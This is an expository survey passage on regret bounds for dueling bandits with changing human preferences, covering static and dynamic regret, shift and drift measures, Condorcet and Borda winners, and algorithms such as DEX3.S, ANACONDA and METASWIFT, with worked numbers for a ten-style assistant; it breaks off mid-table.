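# Regret Bounds for Learning Human Preferences Continually as Tasks and Preferences Change

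## Learning from comparisons while in use, and how regret scores it

In machine learning, regret is how much worse a system does, because it has to learn while in use, than an imagined system that knew the right choices from the start. The difference is added up over every choice, and a regret bound is a proof that this total stays below a limit given by some formula. Most such proofs concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options and sees only the result of the option it chose. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines.

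Feedback about what people want usually takes the form of comparisons. Researchers have studied learning from comparisons since about 2009 as the dueling bandit problem, in which the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, attribute the field's popularity to the fact that people find it easier and quicker to pick the better of two things than to score either one. Web search was an early application. A search engine can interleave two candidate rankings on one page and observe how the user responds (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015, *Contextual Dueling Bandits*). More recently, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, framed the training of language models on human preferences as a dueling bandit problem.

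### One round, and a running example

A round has four steps.

1. A request arrives (for a language model, a prompt).
2. The system chooses two candidate outputs.
3. A person compares them and picks the better one, which gives the system a single bit.
4. The system updates its estimates of what people prefer, and the next round begins.

ChatGPT already does this on occasion, as Liu and colleagues point out, when it shows a user two answers and asks for a choice.

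The running example is an assistant that can answer in K = 10 styles, such as terse, step by step or full of examples, and that will handle T = 1,000,000 interactions. Each style is an arm. The example assumes that how good each style is doesn't depend on the request, which is false for any real assistant. Contextual versions of the problem remove this assumption by replacing arms with policies, which are rules that map requests to outputs, and the learner looks for a good policy. The definitions below stay almost the same after that change, but the numbers don't carry over, because a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses and a bound that grows with K is useless when K has no limit.

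The assistant has to learn a preference matrix. Its entry P(a, b) is the probability that a person prefers style a to style b in one comparison, so P(b, a) = 1 − P(a, b) and P(a, a) = ½. With ten styles, that leaves 45 unknown probabilities. Each comparison of a and b is like one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability P(a, b), and the closer P(a, b) is to ½, the more comparisons it takes to tell which style is better.

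The Bradley–Terry model cuts the unknowns down. It gives every arm a number r, its reward, and makes the preference depend only on the difference:

P(a, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If style a has reward 2 and style b has reward 1, then P(a, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so people pick a in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A style with reward 0 would lose to a about 88 times in 100. Only differences in reward matter, so nine numbers replace the 45. The model remains the default in current theory. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), for example, build on it in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*.

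The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a comparison between a very good answer and a very bad one almost always comes out the same way and gives little information about how far apart they are. Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure this flatness with a constant κ, the inverse of the curve's smallest slope over the pairs considered. With rewards between −5 and 5, κ can exceed 22,000, and several earlier regret bounds contain it as a multiplier. Their bound keeps κ out of the leading term, so they conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct readings of the reward. A lower-order term still contains κ, so this conclusion is most reliable for long runs.

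### Scoring a round

Suppose there is an arm that no other arm beats more than half the time. This is a Condorcet winner; call it w. The margin of w over another arm a is P(w, a) − ½, and the standard regret of a round in which the system shows a and b is the average of the two margins:

regret = ½ [ (P(w, a) − ½) + (P(w, b) − ½) ]

If people prefer the best style to the first output 60% of the time and to the second 70% of the time, the margins are 0.1 and 0.2, and the round's regret is their average, 0.15. The regret of a round is at most ½. The survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, also lists strong regret, which uses the margin of the worse output, and weak regret, which uses only the margin of the better one. Weak regret fits a user who reads both answers and keeps the one they like, while the average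 fits a user who has to put up with both.

When w is strictly better than every other style, the regret is zero only if the system compares w with itself, and comparing a style with itself gives no information. Every informative comparison therefore adds regret, and the difficulty is making enough of them to find w without making too many. The system also can't calculate its own regret while running, because it doesn't yet know which style is w. And since regret is measured against the best of the ten styles on offer, an assistant can have very low regret even if all ten are bad.

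Work on language models often measures regret in units of reward, as the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two shown. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin between two arms of similar quality is about a quarter of the difference in their rewards.

### Static regret

Static regret sums these losses over T rounds against one fixed arm, the one that makes the sum largest in hindsight. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) gives the minimax optimal rate for K arms with fixed preferences as order √(KT). This means that some algorithm achieves this rate on every problem, and no algorithm can beat it on the hardest ones.

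The upper bound in that statement follows from running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. The first copy chooses a, the second chooses b, and each receives a reward of 1 if its arm wins. Compared with a fixed arm w, the first copy's expected reward is lower by P(w, b) − P(a, b) and the second's by P(w, a) − P(b, a). Because P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1, these two shortfalls add up to P(w, a) + P(w, b) − 1, which is twice the regret of the round. The regret of the pair is therefore the average of the two copies' regrets, so known bounds for ordinary bandits carry over.

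However, each copy's rewards depend on what the other copy does, so the algorithm must handle rewards that follow no fixed pattern. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) uses EXP3, an algorithm that gives exponentially more weight to arms with a better estimated record and keeps a little probability on all the others. Its regret is √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, even when the preference matrix changes arbitrarily from round to round.

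For the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms, √(KT) is √10,000,000, or about 3,160. An assistant that always showed styles that lose 60–40 to the best one would accumulate a regret of 100,000.

√(KT) grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round, √(K/T), falls as the rounds accumulate. With K = 10, it is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds, 0.01 after 100,000 and about 0.003 after a million. At 0.003, the best style would beat the outputs shown about 50.3% of the time on average. Regret is called sublinear when the average loss per interaction goes to zero, even though the total can keep growing forever. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss does not go to zero.

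If the best arm leads every other by a gap Δ, the total is smaller still. Saha and Gaillard prove a bound of order K log(T)/Δ, which is about 1,400 for the running example with a gap of 0.1, again without constants.

### Dynamic regret

Static regret is a poor score once preferences change. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example in which arm 1 always beats arm 2 in the first half of the run and always loses to it in the second. An assistant that shows arm 1 against itself throughout has zero regret measured against arm 1. Measured against arm 2, its regret is −½ per round in the first half and +½ per round in the second, which also sums to zero. Its static regret is therefore zero, even though it gave people the option they all liked less for the half a million interactions in the second half.

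Dynamic regret uses the same formula but replaces w with w_t, the best arm in round t. The same assistant now loses nothing in the first half and ½ per round in the second, so its total is T/4, or 250,000. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) traces dynamic regret to Zinkevich in 2003 and describes static regret as too optimistic when the best decision drifts. Static regret can also mislead in the other direction. A learner that switched at exactly the right moment would have a static regret of −T/4, because it would do better than any fixed arm.

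In this example, an assistant that has settled on arm 1 and compares it only with itself never receives information about the reversal. If it still compared the two arms occasionally and detected the reversal within 1,000 rounds, those rounds would add at most 500 to its regret.

No learner can always keep dynamic regret sublinear. Suppose a fair coin decides before each round which of two arms is best. If the learner shows the same arm twice, it is wrong half the time and has regret ½ when it is, so its expected regret is ¼. If it shows one of each, its regret is always ¼. Every strategy therefore has expected regret T/4 over T rounds. More data doesn't help, because the learner only finds out which arm was best in rounds that are already over. Kleine Buening and Saha put the regret at ½ or more per round, with an opponent who picks the preference matrix to counter the learner's choice,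 but by their own formula a mixed pair has regret ¼. Regret grows linearly either way. Suk and Agarwal construct a three-arm family in which the order flips at random each round, and on which any algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least T/8.

Every positive result therefore has to assume some limit on change. Saha and Gupta use two measures of change. S is the number of times the preference matrix changes. The total variation V_T is the largest change in any entry of the matrix from one round to the next, summed over the run. When S is known in advance, they reach a dynamic regret of order √(SKT).

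### When no arm is best

All of this assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, but there may be none even if every person has consistent tastes. Suppose 40% of users rank three styles A, B, C in that order, 20% rank them B, C, A, and the other 40% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 80% of users, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%, so each style loses to another. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this, since r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible, so the Bradley–Terry model rules out such populations by assumption.

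One solution is to choose the Borda winner, the arm with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen other arm. Here A scores 0.6, C scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, so A wins, although most people prefer C to A. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) defends this choice on the grounds that a Borda winner always exists and is more robust to errors in the estimated preferences. Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of an arm can change the winner. If three duplicates of A are added, A's score drops to 0.54 and C's rises to 0.56, though nobody's preferences have changed. This looks like a serious defect for a system that generates many near-identical candidates.

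Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner instead, a lottery over arms that beats each arm with probability at least 0.5. In the example, it plays A with probability 0.2, B with 0.2 and C with 0.6, and it beats each of the three with probability exactly 0.5. They prove that such a lottery exists for every preference matrix by treating the matrix as a symmetric two-player game and applying von Neumann's minimax theorem. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all its weight on that arm. The static bound of Saha and Gupta also holds against any fixed lottery, including the von Neumann winner of the preferences averaged over the run.

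The definition of the winner affects how slowly regret can grow, as well as which option wins. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) shows that when preferences can change arbitrarily and regret is measured against the Borda winner, the optimal static regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Including each rate's dependence on K, regret in the running example rises from about 3,160 to about 21,500.

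*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models judge long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These judges were all older models, with no humans among them. Some of the cycles may also reflect inconsistent choices between nearly equal answers rather than cycles in the underlying probabilities, since deciding each of the three comparisons by a fair coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The theoretical case for worry is firmer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with a fixed panel of at least three labelers who rank responses at random according to bounded weights, the chance that any response is a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows. The set of all possible answers to a prompt probably has no Condorcet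 winner, though a set of ten styles may well have one.

### New task, shift, drift, noise

Suppose the terse style has been winning 60% of its comparisons with the step-by-step style, but won only 52 of the last hundred. The drop has four possible explanations, which call for different responses.

A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 averages 60 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a count of 52 could be noise. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) calls a bandit stationary if the distribution of a sequence of rewards depends only on which arms the learner chose, not on when it chose them. Results can therefore vary from comparison to comparison even when the bandit is stationary. For the same reason, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes outliers and one-off deviations from its notion of change.

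A shift is an abrupt change in the preferences themselves. If people prefer the terse style on Monday but not on Tuesday, comparisons from before the change become misleading evidence. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the change in consumer behavior at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

Drift is gradual change. Suppose the terse style's 60% falls evenly to 40% over the million interactions. Total variation for this pair is 0.2, the same as for a single jump from 60% to 40%, and the average per round, v, is 0.0000002. But S is 999,999, compared with 1 for the jump, because the matrix changes in every round. S is therefore a good measure of shifts but not of drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first signs of a gradual change are also easy to mistake for random noise. When the 60% has fallen to 58%, for example, the assistant needs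 about 2,400 comparisons at that level to bring its standard error down to 0.01.

A new task is different from a shift in preferences. If users who used to ask for recipes begin to send contracts for review, and prefer long answers about contracts, their preferences about recipes haven't changed. The old comparisons remain valid for recipes but don't show what users prefer for contracts. The difference is often visible in the request itself, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) argues that predictable differences, such as rewards that are lower at night than by day, are often clearer when treated as context than as change in the environment. In the theory, a task is a block of rounds with its own preference parameters. A system that mistakes a new task for a shift discards valid comparisons, while the opposite mistake keeps outdated ones in use.

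### What regret leaves out

Regret measures loss, not the number of human judgments. In the four-step protocol above, the assistant collects a million comparisons whether its regret is 3,000 or 300,000. If it identifies the best style after 10,000 rounds and shows that style against itself from then on, people must still make the other 990,000 judgments, which add no regret and provide no information.

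*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) separates regret from the number of queries by letting the system decide in each round whether to ask for a comparison. The system chooses two outputs and incurs regret in every round, but the query count includes only the rounds in which it asks. Which measure matters more depends on who does the judging. Liu and colleagues contrast an assistant in service, where every response reaches a user and cumulative regret is the natural score, with paid annotators, where the labels are the expense and showing a bad answer does no harm as long as the comparison is informative. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an assistant that asks 100 questions, settles on a style that loses 60–40 to the best one and never asks again needs very little human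 effort, but its regret over a million interactions is about 100,000.

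## Counting shifts and adding up drift

Bounds on dynamic regret depend on how much the preferences change. With P_t for the preference matrix in round t, Saha and Gupta define their two measures of change as:

S = the number of rounds t ≥ 2 in which P_t differs from P_(t−1)

V_T = the sum, over t = 2 to T, of the largest |P_t(a, b) − P_(t−1)(a, b)| among all pairs a, b

Slow drift makes S large but not V_T. Suppose people prefer the terse style to the step-by-step style 90% of the time, and this suddenly drops to 10%. Then S = 1 and V_T = 0.8. If the 90% instead falls evenly to 80% over a million rounds, S = 999,999 but V_T is only 0.1. V_T is the more sensible measure here because people still prefer the terse style.

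V_T can also be misleadingly large. If the terse style's share alternates between 70% and 71% from one round to the next, V_T is about 10,000, although the better style never changes. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) therefore counts only changes in which arm is best. V_T also depends on timing, because it includes only the largest change in each round. If all 45 preference probabilities move by 0.1, V_T rises by 0.1 when they move in the same round and by 4.5 when each moves in a different round.

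Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, treat V_T as a budget for drift in a model with numerical rewards. Their bound is the same whether the drift is spread evenly over the whole run or all occurs in the first third.

### Restarting on a timetable

Old comparisons reduce noise, but they may describe preferences that people no longer have. Besbes and colleagues call this a tension between remembering and forgetting. The simplest way to forget is to discard all estimates every W rounds. The best W minimizes the sum of two losses.

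- **Learning again.** There are T/W blocks. In each one, a learner built for fixed preferences loses about √(KW) compared with the best fixed arm of that block. Over the whole run this comes to (T/W) × √(KW) = T√(K/W).
- **Change within a block.** Suppose the mean rewards move by at most V_i during block i. An arm that is best in one round of the block is then never more than 2V_i below the best arm in any other round, so sticking with it costs at most 2V_i × W. Over all blocks, and without the factor of 2, this comes to W × V_T.

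regret ≈ T√(K/W) + W·V_T

Longer blocks reduce the cost of learning again and raise the cost of change. Up to a constant, the sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which happens at W = K^(1/3) (T/V_T)^(2/3). Putting this W back into the formula gives the drift rate:

regret ≈ K^(1/3) V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3)

In the running example, V_T = 1 would allow the terse style's share to slide between 60% and 40% five times in a million rounds. The best block length is then about 21,500 rounds, so the assistant starts afresh about 46 times. Its total regret is also about 21,500, or 0.022 per round, compared with a total of about 3,160 when preferences were fixed. The regret matches the block length only because V_T = 1 makes W·V_T equal to W. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

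The formula doesn't apply to very small drifts. When V_T is below √(K/T), about 0.003 here, it gives less than √(KT), the regret that learning incurs even without drift. The right figure is then √(KT).

Extending the argument from rewards to comparisons requires a further assumption. Two styles can be nearly tied while one beats a third style 90% of the time and the other beats it only 55% of the time. If the Condorcet winner alternates between the two, V_T hardly rises, but low regret against one doesn't guarantee low regret against the other. The argument works if, in every round, one arm beats each opponent by at least as large a margin as any other arm does. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, call this the general identifiability condition, and Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy it. Saha and Gupta take the same step in their proof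 of the drift rate without stating the condition, so the rate is safest for preferences that satisfy it. If there is only a Condorcet winner, adding up the regret against every arm that wins at some point in a block still gives the same growth in T and V_T, with an extra factor of up to K.

### A few large shifts

A learner that knew when each shift would come could restart exactly then. With S shifts, it would face about S stretches of T/S rounds, and would lose about √(KT/S) in each:

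regret ≈ S × √(KT/S) = √(SKT)

Total regret is highest when the stretches are equal in length. For S = 10, it is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Ten shifts strictly make eleven stretches, and using S + 1 instead of S raises the total to about 10,500. Using S + 1 also gives the static rate when S = 0.

Restarting on a fixed schedule does much worse here. Each shift can spoil up to a whole block of W rounds, so the regret is about T√(K/W) + S·W. For ten shifts, the best W is about 4,600 rounds, and the regret is about 46,000.

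Every run has both an S and a V_T, so the rate to use is the smaller of the two. For the single reversal from 90% to 10%, the shift rate gives about 3,200 and the drift rate about 20,000. For the slow decline to 80%, the drift rate gives 10,000, while the shift rate gives over three million, more than an assistant could lose in a million rounds. For numerical rewards, *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) proves that the drift rate becomes the smaller one when S exceeds K^(−1/3) V_T^(2/3) T^(1/3). With V_T = 1, this threshold is 46 shifts, which is also the number of blocks in the restart calculation.

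### Two learners that never quite forget an arm

Saha and Gupta's algorithm, DEX3.S, reaches the shift rate without being given the times of the shifts, and it never restarts. As in their algorithm for static regret, two copies of EXP3 play each other. Each copy keeps a weight for every style and does the following in every round.

1. It usually picks a style with probability proportional to its weight, and in a small fraction γ of rounds it picks uniformly at random.
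2. It records 1 for a win or 0 for a loss and divides this by the probability with which it picked the style. A win by a style that it picks 1% of the time therefore counts as 100, which makes up for how rarely that style appears. Every style also gets a small bonus, larger for rarely picked styles, which the proof uses to control bad luck.
3. It multiplies each weight by exp(η × estimate), where η sets how fast it learns.
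4. It adds e/T of the total weight, just under three millionths here, to the weight of every style.

The fourth step is new, and it keeps a style's weight from falling below roughly three millionths of the total. Without it, a style that has been losing for half a million rounds would have almost no weight, and after a reversal it might need about as many rounds to recover.

The algorithm still takes time to recover from a shift. For S = 10 it sets η to √(S/(KT)) = 0.001 and makes 2% of its choices at random. Suppose a style at the minimum weight begins to beat the leader 90% of the time. It gains about 0.4 on the leader per round, and its weight must grow by a factor of about 370,000 relative to the leader's, which takes roughly 32,000 rounds. The regret over that period is about 12,800, more than the 10,000 that the shift rate gives for all ten shifts together.

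The difference comes from the logarithm that the rate leaves out. The full guarantee multiplies √(SKT) by ln(KT/δ), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With δ = 1%, this factor is about 21, which raises the bound to about 210,000 before any constant is included. That is about twice the regret of an assistant that always shows styles that lose 60–40 to the best one. At this scale, the rates are useful for judging how regret grows with T, K or S, but they don't predict its size well.

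The guarantee also requires knowing S in advance, because η depends on it. If S is unknown, Saha and Gupta set η to 1/√(KT) and their bound becomes S√(KT), which is about 32,000 for ten shifts instead of 10,000, and about 316,000 for a hundred shifts instead of 32,000. Later algorithms avoid this increase by detecting changes as they run. In both bounds, S needs to count only changes in the winning arm, so changes among the losing styles don't increase either bound. For drift, Saha and Gupta tune η to V_T. Their proof of the drift rate divides the run into blocks, but the algorithm does not.

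Other ways of forgetting work about as well, at least for numerical rewards. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) adapt UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms whose reward could plausibly still be high. They try periodic resets, a sliding window that keeps only recent observations, and a discount that gradually reduces the weight of old ones. All three achieve the best possible order of regret.

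Saha and Gupta tested DEX3.S on simulated preferences and averaged over ten runs. In the test with shifts, the matrix entries took random steps at regular intervals, with K = S = 10. Regret grew as √T, as the theorem predicts, and for long runs DEX3.S did slightly better than both their static algorithm and REX3, an older method. In the drift test, with V_T = 10, regret grew as T^(2/3), but REX3 did almost as well, although its only guarantee is for static regret. The simulations therefore support the growth rates more than they show a large practical benefit from the fourth step. They are also weak evidence about following a Condorcet winner, because the starting probabilities were uniformly random and a random matrix of ten arms has a Condorcet winner only about 2% of the time.

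### Why no learner can beat these rates

To show that no algorithm can improve on √(SKT), Saha and Gupta divide the run into S equal stretches and draw a new winner at random for each. The winner beats every other style with probability ½ + ε. One fixed decoy beats all the remaining styles by the same margin, and those styles tie with each other. Because the draws are independent, comparisons from one stretch don't help a learner identify the winner in the next.

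Finding the winner takes on the order of K/ε² comparisons. If ε is about √(SK/T), this is about as many rounds as there are between shifts, so the learner rarely finds the winner before it changes. It loses about ε per round, or about √(SKT) over T rounds. With ten shifts in the running example, ε is 0.01, so people favour the winner 51–49 and the winner changes every 100,000 rounds.

The same design gives the lower bound for drift. With V_T = 1, the environment can introduce about 46 new winners, each preferred about 52% of the time. A given total amount of drift therefore does the most harm when it is split into jumps too small for the learner to detect before the next one.

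In the printed proof, the constant is negative because ε is too large. Multiplying ε by a small enough constant makes the bound's constant positive and leaves the rate unchanged. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* proves the same two rates for numerical rewards with an explicit constant of about 0.015. For V_T = 1, this guarantees only that the worst-case regret is at least about 325, compared with the 21,500 that the rate gives without its constant. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their values are far apart.

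Shifts make a problem harder even when the best arm has a clear lead. With fixed rewards and a fixed gap between the arms, regret can grow as slowly as log T. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that once the rewards can shift, no policy can guarantee less than order √T. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) proves a lower bound of order √(ST) even for noiseless rewards with constant gaps.

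The regret comes from having to check arms that look worse, in case they have improved. If the learner checks one every n rounds, it makes T/n checks over T rounds, each with some loss, and it may miss a reversal for up to n rounds. The best n for a single possible reversal is √T. In a million rounds, that means 1,000 checks and up to 1,000 rounds with an outdated choice.

A learner that saw the result of every arm in every round wouldn't need such checks. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* shows that its regret can stay constant as T grows, provided the number of shifts and the total noise stay limited. Under drift, however, its regret must still grow as T^(1/3).

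### When the target is the Borda winner

These rates are for regret against the Condorcet winner. Against the Borda winner, the rate is the slower K^(1/3) T^(2/3) even when preferences are fixed.

A Borda score depends on how an arm does against bad opponents as well as good ones. Suppose two good styles tie with each other, but one beats a bad style 91% of the time and the other beats it 90% of the time. Both are Condorcet winners, so a learner looking for a Condorcet winner can choose either. Their Borda scores differ, but comparing the two directly doesn't reveal which score is higher. To find out, a learner has to show people the bad style thousands of times, and it incurs a large regret each time.

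Repeating the restart calculation with the slower static rate gives T·K^(1/3)·W^(−1/3) + W·V_T, and choosing the best W gives regret of K^(1/4) V_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). For shifts, the regret is S^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3). Suk and Agarwal prove that both rates are optimal up to logarithms and give an algorithm that achieves them without knowing S or V_T. For ten shifts in the running example, Saha and Gupta's earlier bound is about 136,000, compared with about 46,000 for the optimal rate.

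| Change over a million rounds | Regret against the Condorcet winner (per round) | Regret against the Borda winner (per round) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,160 (0.003) | 21,500 (0.022) |
| Ten shifts | 10,000 (0.010) | 46,000 (0.046) |
| Total variation of 1 | 21,500 (0.022) | 56,000 (0.056) |

The table shows only leading terms, without constants or logarithms. Its two columns measure losses against different targets, which can conflict, so a larger number in the Borda column doesn't make the Borda winner a worse choice. In an example from Suk and Agarwal, style A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the better Borda score, 0.7 to A's 0.6. An assistant that always shows A has a Borda regret of 0.1 per round, and always showing B gives a Condorcet regret of the same size. Suk and Agarwal use this example to prove that if the winner can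 depend on any weighting of the opponents, every algorithm has a regret of at least T/45 under some weighting. This holds even for an algorithm that knows all the preferences, so no amount of feedback can replace the decision about what counts as best.

### The floor under constant change

With S or V_T fixed, a longer run always brings the average regret down. For an assistant that stays in use, though, it's more natural to assume a steady pace of change, so that twice as many rounds bring twice as much of it. If v is the variation per round, then V_T = vT, and the drift rate becomes:

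regret ≈ K^(1/3) (vT)^(1/3) T^(2/3) = (Kv)^(1/3) T

The average regret per round is (Kv)^(1/3), which does not depend on T. With v at one millionth, as in the running example, it is 0.022 after either one million or ten million rounds. Besbes and colleagues note that their lower bound has this consequence. When the variation budget grows in proportion to T, no policy can match the long-run average reward of an oracle that always knows the best arm. The best block length, K^(1/3) v^(−2/3), does not depend on T either. In the example it is about 21,500 rounds, so comparisons older than that are of little use to the learner however long it has been running.

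Shifts at a steady rate have the same effect. With s shifts per round, the average regret settles at √(sK), or 0.01 for one shift every 100,000 rounds. Halving the floor requires shifts to be four times rarer or drift to be eight times slower. Against the Borda winner, the floor under drift is (Kv)^(1/4), or 0.056, and halving it requires drift to be sixteen times slower.

These lower bounds are worst cases, and drift that never changes the best style need not cause this much regret. Smooth drift is also easier to follow. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) proves lower bounds for numerical rewards that depend on a smoothness parameter β and a coefficient λ, which limits how quickly the rewards can change over the run. For β = 1, which limits only the speed of change, the bound has the same form as the drift rate, and a fixed drift per round again gives a constant average regret.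 For β = 2, where the speed itself can change only gradually, the bound grows as T^(3/5) λ^(1/5) K^(2/5). With λ = 1, this is 0.01 per round in the running example, about half the figure for β = 1. But if the run gets longer while the drift behaves the same way from round to round, λ grows as T² and the bound is again proportional to T, so worst-case average regret does not fall toward zero.

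## Changes that matter, and changes that can be predicted

The number of shifts S and the total variation V_T can both be large even when the best option never changes. Counting only changes in the best option avoids this, but it still includes trivial changes. If two styles are almost tied and swap the lead every hour, the best option changes 24 times a day, although either style would do. None of these measures distinguishes a surprise from a change that follows a known timetable. Counting only significant shifts leaves out changes that add little regret, and the entropy rate of the best action measures how unpredictable the changes are.

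### Significant shifts

Suk and Kpotufe introduced significant shifts in 2022 for numerical rewards, and Kleine Buening and Saha adapted them to comparisons. Let w_s be the best arm in round s. An arm a has significant regret over the rounds from s₁ to s₂ if

sum of [P_s(w_s, a) − ½] over these rounds ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁))

The right-hand side is roughly what a good learner loses over the same stretch when preferences are fixed, so playing an arm below this threshold loses no more than learning would. An arm that is always Δ worse than the best one crosses the threshold after about K/Δ² rounds. With ten styles, that is 1,000 rounds when Δ is 0.1 and 100,000 when Δ is 0.01.

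An arm is safe if it hasn't had significant regret over any interval since the last significant shift. The next significant shift happens in the first round when no arm is safe. The intervals of significant regret can differ from arm to arm. L̃ is the number of significant shifts in the run.

Suppose the terse style beats the step-by-step style 60–40, and the other eight styles always lose to the better of these two by at least 0.1. If a fad reverses the 60–40 preference for 500 rounds, the terse style accumulates a total regret of 50. The threshold for 500 rounds is about 71, so the terse style stays safe and L̃ is 0, even though the winner changed twice. If the reversal is permanent, the terse style's regret crosses the threshold after about 1,000 rounds, which is when the significant shift occurs.

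Counting only significant shifts also gives a much lower regret rate when preferences drift slowly. In the earlier example, where the terse style's 60% falls evenly to 40% over a million rounds, only one significant shift occurs, about 95,000 rounds after the two styles cross. A rate of √(K(L̃ + 1)T) gives a regret of about 4,500 here, while the rate based on total drift, with V_T = 0.2, gives about 12,600.

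### Looking for change on every time scale

A learner can detect a large improvement in an eliminated arm with a short trial, but needs a long trial to detect a small one. Because the size of the improvement isn't known in advance, one approach is to schedule trials of many lengths at random, which Suk and Agarwal attribute to Wei and Luo (2021) and others. Suk and Agarwal's 2023 algorithm and Kleine Buening and Saha's ANACONDA both apply this approach to comparisons.

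1. An episode begins with all K arms on a master list. A base algorithm compares arms and eliminates any arm whose estimated losses over some interval are clearly above the threshold.
2. In the nth round of the episode, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(mn). The possible lengths are 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about T.
3. A replay interrupts the current run, brings back all the arms and eliminates bad ones again. When it ends, the interrupted run resumes with its own shorter list.
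4. An arm that a replay eliminates also comes off the master list. When the master list is empty, no arm is safe any longer, so the algorithm discards its estimates and begins a new episode.

The probability 1/√(mn) keeps the total loss from replays small. In the first n rounds there are about 2√(n/m) replays of length m, and each adds a loss of up to about √(Km), so their total loss is at most about 2√(Kn), whatever the value of m. A million rounds allow only about 20 different lengths, so the replays multiply the unavoidable loss from learning by at most a logarithmic factor.

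Detection is fast enough for a similar reason. If an arm falls behind by Δ, detecting this takes a replay of about K/Δ² rounds. The average wait for a replay of that length is √(Kn)/Δ rounds, and the arm loses Δ in each of them, so the loss during the wait is about √(Kn) for any Δ. For example, 100,000 rounds into an episode, a margin of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds to detect and a margin of 0.01 takes about 100,000, but the loss is about 1,000 in both cases. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to know how many changes there will be or how large they are.

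### Comparing all pairs, or comparing with one candidate

ANACONDA chooses both arms at random from those still active. With ten active styles, each ordered pair comes up in only about one round in 100, so the estimates are noisy and the algorithm eliminates arms slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order K√(ST), where S counts only changes in the winner. With ten such changes in the running example, this is about 33,000. If preferences also satisfy two conditions explained below, the bound improves to K√(L̃T). ANACONDA achieves both bounds without being given S or L̃.

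Suk and Agarwal reduce the dependence on K. In every round, their algorithm, METASWIFT, compares a candidate arm with an arm drawn at random from the active arms, so each active arm meets the candidate at least once in K rounds on average. Older algorithms with a candidate arm rely on learning a ranking of the arms, which doesn't work when the ranking can change in every round without any significant shift. METASWIFT instead adds up each arm's results against the whole sequence of candidates, and an arm that has clearly beaten this sequence becomes the new candidate. Under the same two conditions, its regret is of order √(KL̃T), which is lower than ANACONDA's bound by a factor of √K, or about 3 for ten styles and 10 for a hundred.

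Both bounds also contain a factor of log³(T), which is about 2,600 for a million rounds. Even with no significant shifts and a leading constant of 1, METASWIFT's bound for ten styles exceeds the largest possible regret in runs shorter than about five billion rounds, so simulations are better evidence of regret in realistic runs.

Suk and Agarwal ran 50 simulations of 50,000 rounds with ten arms and Bradley–Terry preferences. When the arms were randomly reordered four times, average regret was 3,346 for METASWIFT, 5,331 for ANACONDA, 14,142 for Interleaved Filtering, which is designed for fixed preferences, and 18,684 for choosing pairs at random. When preferences never changed, Interleaved Filtering's regret was only 140. METASWIFT's was 3,048, about 20 times higher, because it kept checking for changes. Suk and Agarwal tuned each algorithm's constants on simulated problems of the same kind,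 so these figures may be optimistic for other settings.

### When a safe option is impossible to find

With numerical rewards, an algorithm can achieve √(KL̃T) without further conditions. Suk and Agarwal prove that this is impossible for comparisons, even if every round has a Condorcet winner. Their proof uses two preference matrices, P⁺ and P⁻, for three options. Each entry is the probability that the row's option beats the column's option.

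| | A (P⁺) | B (P⁺) | C (P⁺) | A (P⁻) | B (P⁻) | C (P⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ + ε | 1 | ½ | ½ − ε | 0 |
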